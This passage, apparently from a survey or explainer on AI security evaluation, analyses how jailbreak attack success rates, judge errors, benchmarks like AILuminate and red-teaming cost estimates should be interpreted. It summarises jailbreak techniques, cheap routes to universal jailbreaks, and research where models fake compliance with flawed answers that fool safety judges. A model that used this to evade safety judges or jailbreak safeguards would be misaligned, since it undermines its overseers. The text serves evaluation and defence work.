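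$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of outputs in the test, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. This gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%. A tester who trusted the judge completely would have reported 20% plus or minus 2.5 points, and would have been too confident as well as probably wrong.

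Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the false positive rate, so it makes sense to label more failures. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would split the 200 human labels into about 160 failures and 40 successes, which narrows the interval from about ±7 points to about ±6.

The correction requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the two are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. If they are close, the correction magnifies small errors. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, a one-point error in the ASR moves the corrected rate by ten points. The corrected rate is negative if the ASR is lower than the estimated FPR.

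The error rates also have to apply to the model being tested. Lee and colleagues show that the share of successes in the labelled sample can differ from the share in the test, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, these rates differ between systems A and B. Correcting system B's score with error rates measured on system A gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. The true rate is 50%, so the corrected score is further off than the original 60%.

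*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, where judges decided whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models made the worse model appear better, with high confidence. Judging harmfulness is a different task, but I see no reason to expect judges to be more consistent at it.

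### Successes that a judge misses

Low-cost judges can also make a model look much safer than it is. Bin Safi gave the same 900 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to eight judges, which sorted them into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The share of compliant answers ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b.

Llama 3.1 8B judged 900 responses from another model, Gemma 3 12B, and labelled none of them compliant. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. Llama had labelled 96 of the 128 as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. Many of the attacks asked for the harmful content as fiction or history, and the small judges apparently labelled the answers by their style and missed the instructions in them. The reference judge may also have missed many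 compliant answers. On a sample that people also labelled, it put compliance at 14.9% and they put it at 28.2%, though after weighting, the sample had an effective size of only about 33 responses.

The formula can't correct a score like this, because a judge that never reports a success has a true positive rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out more generally that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. Bin Safi suggests publishing how often the judge used each category. Seeing zero compliant answers next to 180 evasions would at least prompt someone to read the evasions.

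### An audit of judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, concludes that judges do little better than chance on the outputs of attacked models. The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench to test five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One attack repeated the plain request, and another, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge screened the outputs, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

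The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 outputs. The paper also notes that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before, so the top three ratings can't make up more than 60%. People therefore considered only about a fifth of the flagged outputs harmful, a worse result for StrongREJECT than the paper's description of the data as "relatively balanced" suggests.

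The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B under repeated plain requests, and 58% of the time on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold at which a judge reports a success would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

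These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of around 90% that Mu found, including 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier on one of the sets. The results differ partly because the audit included only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals. On a test with 9,000 obvious refusals and 1,000 confusing outputs, a judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall but useless on the outputs that matter. However, one of Mu's sets also excluded refusals, and the best judges still did well on it. The audit's outputs were probably harder because they had already misled one judge, in many cases after thousands of attempts. The near-chance accuracy in the audit therefore measures how well judges recheck another judge's positives, and their accuracy over a whole test would be higher.

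Because of the screening, the audit also contains no information about successes that StrongREJECT missed. The researchers correct an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. With one attempt per goal, this product equals TPR·*α*, which excludes the false successes but doesn't add back the missed ones, so it is too low unless the TPR is 100%.

The human labellers rated whether the model complied and did not check whether its instructions would work. An answer with broken code could count as harmful if it was clearly an attempt to help. Even fewer of the flagged outputs would have counted as successes if the standard had required usable instructions.

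### False successes over many attempts

When an attack counts as successful if any of *N* outputs is flagged, false positives accumulate as real successes do. For a request that never gets a harmful answer, the retry formula with the FPR in place of *p* gives the chance of at least one false success. This chance is 63% after 100 attempts with an FPR of 1%, or after 10,000 attempts with an FPR of 0.01%. For large *N*, ASR@N can therefore approach 100% even if the model never gives a harmful answer, and the correction for single attempts doesn't apply to ASR@N.

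In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest after. Some attacks use a judge's scores to choose the next attempt, so they may end up searching for the judge's mistakes.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of only one. If each flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is real rises from 22% with one output to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But the outputs probably aren't independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar answers. If the model never complies with that request, all ten flagged outputs are mistakes. Having a person read the flagged outputs is safer and takes only a few minutes per request.

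### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

Some answers would pass a quick human check but be useless to an attacker. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues gave models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply, and many models chose to pretend. In one case, QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

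In a second experiment, the researchers told more than 80 models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. These answers misled every judge tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations could detect the deception, but outsiders can't use them on a hosted model. Because the researchers either gave models the option to pretend or told them to, the experiments don't show how often models do this in ordinary jailbreak tests.

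Wu and colleagues ran five existing judging methods on 154 of these deliberately flawed answers. The methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks, with StrongREJECT accepting the most. Their own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It accepted 42% of the flawed answers. They also applied SEAV to answers that four earlier benchmarks had counted as successes, and on three of the benchmarks it rejected between 22% and 51%. These rejection rates are rough because SEAV accepts many flawed answers and may reject some valid ones.

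Another approach is to measure usefulness on questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak} - \text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak}}$$

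Attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals differed widely in how much they lowered the model's accuracy. Some barely lowered it, while one that rewrote the question reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

Those were older models, and the jailbreak tax has since fallen. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 7.7%. The loss may be larger on longer tasks, since it averaged 40% in a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent. Even so, a jailbroken answer from a strong model may still be useful.

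A risk estimate has to use the same definition of success for the attack's success rate and for the harm per success. Suppose a model answers 40% of attempts instead of refusing, and half of those answers are useless. An analyst can multiply 40% by the average harm of all the answers, or 20% by the average harm of the working ones. Multiplying 40% by the average harm of the working answers would make the estimate twice as high as it should be.

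### Checking the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, because a single overall figure can hide differences like the one between systems A and B. This requires human labels for every combination, including labels for outputs that the judge did not flag.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and people confirm 60 of them as successes. The tester then draws 300 of the other 9,900 at random, and people find no successes among them. By the rule of three from earlier, up to about 1% of the unflagged outputs, or 99, could still be successes, so the true total is between 60 and about 160. To lower the upper figure to 70, people would have to label roughly 3,000 unflagged outputs without finding a success.

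## What attack success rates and benchmark scores measure

Even if judges never made mistakes, two attack success rates might still not be comparable. Suppose a team reports a success rate of 65% for a new jailbreak and 40% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The comparison would be invalid if the researchers had counted survival after two years in one group and after three years in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often make this kind of mistake.

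### What an ASR estimates

In statistics, the *estimand* is the true quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. In the trial, it is the survival rate among all the patients who might get the treatment, only a few of whom are in the trial. For an ASR, Chouldechova and colleagues specify the estimand with success criteria (which responses would really count as a success), a distribution of goals (what attackers want, and how often), and the conditions of the attack, such as the model's settings and what the attacker can see. The estimand also depends on how testers combine several attempts at a goal into one result.

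Let *g* be a goal drawn from the distribution *D*, let *y<sub>k</sub>* be the response to the *k*th attempt under the chosen conditions, and let *s* be 1 if a response meets the success criteria and 0 if not. The estimands for one attempt and for *K* attempts are then

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{g \sim D}\left[s(g, y_1) = 1\right] \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr_{g \sim D}\left[\max_{k \le K} s(g, y_k) = 1\right]$$

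Testers can't observe these quantities directly, so they use substitutes. For the email assistant, they might be:

| | What the company wants to know about | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A private message reaches a stranger | A program finds the salary email in the outgoing mail |
| Goals | Whatever attackers want from real mailboxes | 200 goals that the testers thought of |
| Conditions | Any email a stranger can send | One prepared email per goal, in a mock mailbox |
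| Attempts | As many as attackers make | One |

Two attack success rates can support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the quantities they are meant to estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A larger test doesn't help with either condition, and precise success criteria aren't enough to meet them. If success meant that the response contained the word "hibiscus", everyone scoring the responses would get the same count, but that count wouldn't measure safety.

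### Different numbers of attempts

Because an ASR is a share of goals and not of attacks, testers can raise it just by allowing more attempts per goal.

The main cases that Chouldechova and colleagues examine involve models from 2023. In one, Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an established one on Llama 2 13B, reported ASRs of 89% and 31% respectively, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But their method generated 392 responses for each goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, while the established method generated only one. If all the goals were equally hard, a success rate of 0.56% per response would be enough to reach 89% in 392 attempts.

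This doesn't show that the established method was better. A fairer comparison would have given that method 392 attempts too, which Chouldechova and colleagues say was possible because it creates 500 versions of each prompt as it runs.

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by collecting 49 responses per goal at each of 49 settings. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At a higher temperature, some goals that had always succeeded occasionally fail, while some that had never succeeded gain a small chance, which is often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts. The settings therefore matter much more to an attacker who tries repeatedly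 than to someone who asks once.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes two attacks whose ranking reversed when the limits on the number of responses changed. On Vicuna 7B, a model from 2023, an attack that rewrites the request achieved 64% of 50 goals, and an attack called DeepInception achieved 32%. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per goal, and DeepInception only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception achieved 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one. The paper recommends reporting how success rises with the number of responses, which would let readers compare attacks at any number they choose.

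Other conditions can matter as much as the number of attempts. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. The ASR for Gemini 3 Pro was 18.1% with single prompts and 73.4% with conversations, and for GPT-5.4 it was 2.7% and 24.7%. Some increase is expected because a conversation gives the attacker more chances. But Nova Lite's ASR was 35 percentage points lower in conversations, so one figure can't simply be converted into the other.

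### Plain repetition as a baseline

A new jailbreak should at least work better than sending the plain request repeatedly. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with about 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline was the plain request sent only once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded for 31% of goals and the best jailbreak for 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. The repetition experiment also used a temperature of 2.0, at which models often produce incoherent text, and the judge had 50 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success.

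*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated 50 plain requests from AdvBench to the same model under more ordinary conditions, with 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. A keyword rule counted every request as a success, and a judge model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions counted 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. In the paper's main test, with one response per request, none of the three judging methods found any successes. Repetition is therefore a strong baseline, though 83% probably overstates its strength. A study that allows a jailbreak 50 attempts should allow the plain request the same number.

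Readers often can't tell whether a study has done this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Other researchers can recalculate an ASR with a different number of attempts only if the authors saved the individual responses and verdicts.

### Requests that test the wrong thing

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Between 31% and 52% of the plain requests succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

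The success rates may be high because many of the requests were harmless, which is a simpler explanation than that the models were very unsafe. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. Most of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed or didn't clearly forbid. The repetition experiment used the same 160 requests, which is another reason to think that 83% is too high.

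Requests can also be too obviously harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" were unusually common in AdvBench and HarmBench, which supplied the requests for several experiments in earlier sections, including Larsen's. They argue that real attackers try to hide what they want, so these requests mainly test whether a model reacts to alarming words. The ten models they tested complied with an average of only 3.9% of AdvBench's requests when the wording was left unchanged, but few serious attackers would write such requests.

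Their evidence about how attackers write is fairly thin, because they compared the two benchmarks with a set of school mathematics problems rather than with records of real attacks. Some people with harmful aims presumably ask bluntly, and a benchmark of blunt requests is a reasonable test of how a model responds to them, as long as the result is not treated as an estimate for all attackers.

The evidence of duplication is stronger. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to at least one other request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of mathematics problems.

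Duplicates make a test less informative than one with the same number of distinct requests. If 45% of the requests have a near-duplicate, the 520 requests contain at most about 400 different ones. With the looser threshold, there are at most about 290. If a model refused every request, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.6% if all 520 were distinct, but about 1.0% if only 290 were. The loss of information is probably smaller than this, since models sometimes respond differently to small changes in wording. Duplicates also give extra weight to the goals they repeat.

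### Training on the test

Once a benchmark is public, its requests can end up in a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score. This contamination may teach the model to refuse those particular requests without making it much safer in general.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy. It correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public sources but 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. The gap between the two sets was 6.5 points for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, one of IBM's guard models.

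Contamination could explain the large gap, but so could differences between the two sets of prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business, which may make them harder to detect. The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts, ten of 145 compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard model that approved everything would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of over 30 points, even if it had never seen any of them.

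To measure the effect of contamination (training on the benchmark's own prompts) separately from other causes, a researcher would need new prompts written by the same procedure and with the same mix of types as the old ones. If a model did much worse on the new prompts, contamination would be the most likely reason. Benchmark designers can prepare for this comparison by keeping some of their prompts secret from the start.

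### When scores bunch together

*Saturation* is a different problem, which can occur even if no model has seen the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used text benchmarks for language models, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. A new benchmark may therefore not stay useful for long.

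These were mostly general benchmarks, but the same thing can happen to tests of refusals. The average ASR on AdvBench's plain requests is 3.9%, which leaves little room to tell models apart. If one model complies with 2% of such requests and another with 4%, there is a 39% chance that the second will comply with no more requests than the first in a test of 50. A jailbreak that works nearly every time on every model is just as useless for ranking them.

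A security benchmark is saturated when every new model scores close to zero. The models may all be safe, or they may have become good at refusing one familiar kind of request. Testers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they need to try different requests.

### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons has tried to avoid several of these problems in its AILuminate series. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Each model first answered 1,200 plain requests from twelve categories of harm. It then answered them again after a program had transformed every request with each of a set of known jailbreak tactics. The same judge model assessed both sets of answers. The main result is the *resilience gap*:

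$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe share on plain requests} - \text{safe share under attack}$$

Under attack, a request gets one response for each tactic, so the gap concerns the average response and not whether any tactic worked.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 models with downloadable weights and reported the results anonymously. They started from the top 100 open models on a public leaderboard and skipped any that needed extra work to run, so the 39 are not a representative sample. The average share of safe responses fell 19.8 points, from 79.9% without an attack to 60.1% with one. The drop was within six points of this average in eleven of the twelve harm categories, so no single category accounted for it.

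MLCommons' official results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows that all 39 models scored lower under attack and 35 dropped by at least one grade. No model was graded above "Good" under attack. The grades are relative to a reference model, and judging from the cut-offs on the results page, a model can be graded "Good" even if up to 23% of its responses are unsafe.

The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, although some had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. If one tactic produced unsafe answers 90% of the time and nine others did so 10% of the time, the average would be 18%, but an attacker who knew to use the strongest tactic would succeed 90% of the time. Adding more weak tactics would improve the model's score without making the model safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on which tactics they include, and say that the selection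 should represent how people attack systems in practice.

They also say that the grades don't measure risk. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so they suggest one could argue that any number of unsafe responses above zero represents nearly the same risk. This seems too strong, because an attack that takes thousands of attempts costs more and gives the company more chances to notice it. But they are right that a drop of 20 points doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

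The judge is a more serious limitation. Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 labelled items that they had transformed with all the attack tactics. It classified 17.1% of the unsafe responses as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. On the plain requests, it flagged only 20.1% of all responses, which would be impossible if it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones there too. Unless the labelled set was unrepresentative, the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses to plain requests than to transformed ones.

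Some of the resilience gap may therefore come from the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses to plain requests and 29.7% of safe responses under attack, and missed 17.1% of unsafe responses in both cases. The correction from the previous section would then put the true share of unsafe responses at about 14% without an attack and 19% with one, a gap of about five points instead of 20. The 10% is invented, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on error rates that nobody measured separately.

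Version 0.7 followed in February 2026 and contains no scores. MLCommons announced it with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in the accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, that they had not analysed the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. They therefore could not tell whether apparent failures were the models' or the judge's, and a published comparison of models might have been misleading.

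The paper classifies jailbreaks by how they manipulate the prompt and assigns each attack prompt to exactly one category. If a new version of a benchmark contains a different mix of attacks, scores may improve even though the models haven't. A fixed classification lets testers keep the mix constant, or at least report results for each category.

Maple and colleagues' classification covers only single English prompts written by a user. It excludes prompt injection through documents or tools, so a model's result would give the company behind the email assistant little information about its main problem.

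In version 1.0 of the benchmark, which MLCommons published later in 2026, 18.65% of responses under attack were unsafe, compared with 39.9% in version 0.5. Version 1.0 tested eight models instead of 39 and used different requests, tactics and judges, so the drop does not show that open models became twice as safe. Testing the same models on both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the benchmark.

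### What a good benchmark can establish

Benchmarks work well for checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Testers can keep the requests, the attacks and the judge the same, so only the model changes between the two tests. Because both versions answer the same requests, testers can also look only at the requests where the results differ.

For example, suppose the old version fails on 20 of 264 requests and the new one on 30. If each version had answered its own random set of requests, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. But suppose both versions answer the same 264 requests and both fail on 18 of them. Then 12 requests produce a failure only in the new version, and two only in the old one. If nothing had changed, each of these 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least this uneven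 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation also allows for randomness in the output, which is as likely to change a verdict in one direction as the other.

A developer who finds such a regression can look for what the 12 new failures have in common. They should also check that the judge isn't marking answers as failures just because the new version words them differently. With so few responses, a person can do this in a few minutes.

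A benchmark can also show that a known attack works. If a model gives a usable harmful answer to a published jailbreak, anyone who finds that jailbreak may be able to get one too, even if the other requests in the benchmark are unrealistic. A developer can hold back a release because of this result. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is secure, because the developer may have trained it on that attack, and a real attacker would try something else.

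The company could test each update to the email assistant on its 200 prepared emails, and block the update if an attack that used to fail now succeeds repeatedly. It should also keep some emails hidden from the developers and add any attack that a customer or researcher reports. The resulting attack success rate would still not predict how many real attacks will succeed, but the company would find out about a broken defence before its customers did.

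## What red teaming can and cannot establish

A company whose assistant passes a benchmark still doesn't know whether an attacker could invent a new attack that works. Red teams try to find out by looking for one. Finding one proves that it's possible, but a failed search doesn't rule it out, and how much doubt remains depends on how well the team looked.

### One success is enough

Suppose a red team writes an email that makes the assistant forward a user's messages to a stranger, and the email works again when someone else sends it. This shows that an email can make the assistant leak messages, no matter how many other emails fail. Testing cannot rule out every such email, because there are far too many possible emails to try.

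A red team's success has to be real, so a person should check that the judge didn't make a mistake. The attack also has to fall within the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers and similar systems, points out that an attack outside the limits a defence claims to handle can be useful research but does not break the defence. For example, if the red team had edited the assistant's instructions, it would have learned nothing about what strangers who can only send email could do.

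Proof that a model is vulnerable can also go out of date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak that AISI developed against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell from AISI's test whether the version on sale was still vulnerable.

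### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let *v* be the probability, before the search, that the system has a vulnerability of the kind the team is looking for. Let *d* be the chance that the team would find it if it exists. After a failed search, the probability that the vulnerability exists is

$$\frac{v(1-d)}{v(1-d)+(1-v)}$$

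Suppose the probability that a system has a particular vulnerability is 90% before red teaming, which seems reasonable given how many systems have failed. If the red team had a 50% chance of finding the vulnerability if it existed, and found nothing, the probability falls only to 82%. If the team had a 95% chance, the probability falls to 31%.

Nobody can measure *d* directly, because it is the chance of finding something that nobody has found. A team can check whether *d* is close to zero for every system by running the same search on one that it expects to be weak, much as biologists include a sample that ought to test positive. If the search fails on the weak system too, its failure elsewhere means very little. Success shows that the team can break weak systems, but its chance against a strong one may be much lower.

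Deliberate searching is much better than random testing at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone trying to cause it may succeed quickly. If a competent red team finds nothing, that is better evidence against such failures than if the same number of random inputs had revealed nothing.

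### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

To make *d* as high as possible, security testers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs are hard to keep secret, and a system that is safe only because attackers haven't studied it may stop being safe as soon as they do.

Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The rules of an email filter would probably not meet the second condition, because an attacker with a subscription could test emails on their own account.

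An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against a particular defence. Suppose the company trains a filter on its 200 test emails, and the filter then blocks 198 of them. The success rate has fallen to 1%, but whoever wrote those emails had never seen the filter. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with such non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use. They tell researchers who have just built a defence to change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to break it. They had good reason, because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences for image classifiers.

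Many language model researchers have made the same mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences and found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks that the designers tried, but they were poor estimates of what an attacker could do after reading the paper. However, Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their result is weaker evidence about commercial systems that combine several defences. They also warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure.

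### How long it takes to break a model

If almost every system breaks eventually, red teams can still measure how much work it takes to break one. AISI measured a 40-fold increase between two models in the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The earlier model took ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked, while the later one took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new jailbreak.

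In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that luck affects how long a single search takes. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any given minute, one seven-hour search would be compatible with an average of anywhere from about two to 280 hours. The factor of 40 is therefore very uncertain. The change from a public attack to a new one is probably better evidence of progress, since it doesn't depend on the expert's luck.

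Testers also improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress. The team that spent seven hours on the later model was presumably better than it had been six months before. If so, the hours understate how much the safeguards improved. But better attacks can also reduce the number of hours without any change to the model. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

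The time needed also varies a lot between companies. Davies gives rough figures of 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. He attributes the difference mostly to how much each company has invested in safeguards, and data from a public competition support his explanation. AISI used scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, to measure models' general capability, and found that it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to the competitors' attacks (R² = 0.097).

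Attack effort can also be measured in computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, because a success rate at a fixed number of queries doesn't reflect how much computation the attack needed. Within a single model, the count varied by up to a factor of about five between categories of harm. Counting operations is more repeatable than timing an expert, but it doesn't account for the expert's ideas, which may be the scarcest resource.

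### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models in June and July 2026, using requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They wrote 72 requests for each domain and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain.

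The researchers started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tested each one on eight requests per domain. They tested combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 others, and those that again worked on at least half on the full 72.

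| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Price of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two prices are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, the search found 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each, for a total of about $3,700.

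None of the 1,000 random combinations worked against two of the models, so Timm and colleagues could calculate only a lower limit on the cost of finding one that does. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work against these models, with 95% confidence. An attacker choosing at random should therefore expect to try more than about 330 combinations before finding one that works, and Timm and colleagues estimate that 330 attempts would cost $14,200.

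Finding nothing is informative because the same search broke Grok 63 times, which shows that the method works on some models. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the pool that FAR.AI sampled from could still contain hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks, and there may be others that use different techniques.

### How firm the prices are

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find just one. Their attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is

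$$\text{cost} = c\,(8+95s)\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot r$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that remain after the first eight requests, so the bracketed term is the average number of attempts per combination. *V* is the number of combinations tested and *W* is the number expected to pass both stages. The factor *r* is at least 1 and is larger when the successful combinations resemble each other.

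In an invented example, each attempt costs $0.10, 10% of combinations survive the first stage, and 20 in 1,000 pass both stages. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs $1.75. If *r* is 1.5, the attacker should expect to try 75 combinations, at a total cost of about $130.

The next table shows the results for this attacker and for one who skips the first stage and gives every combination the full test. The ranges cover four of the five domains and leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

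| Model | Attacker who screens first | Attacker who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

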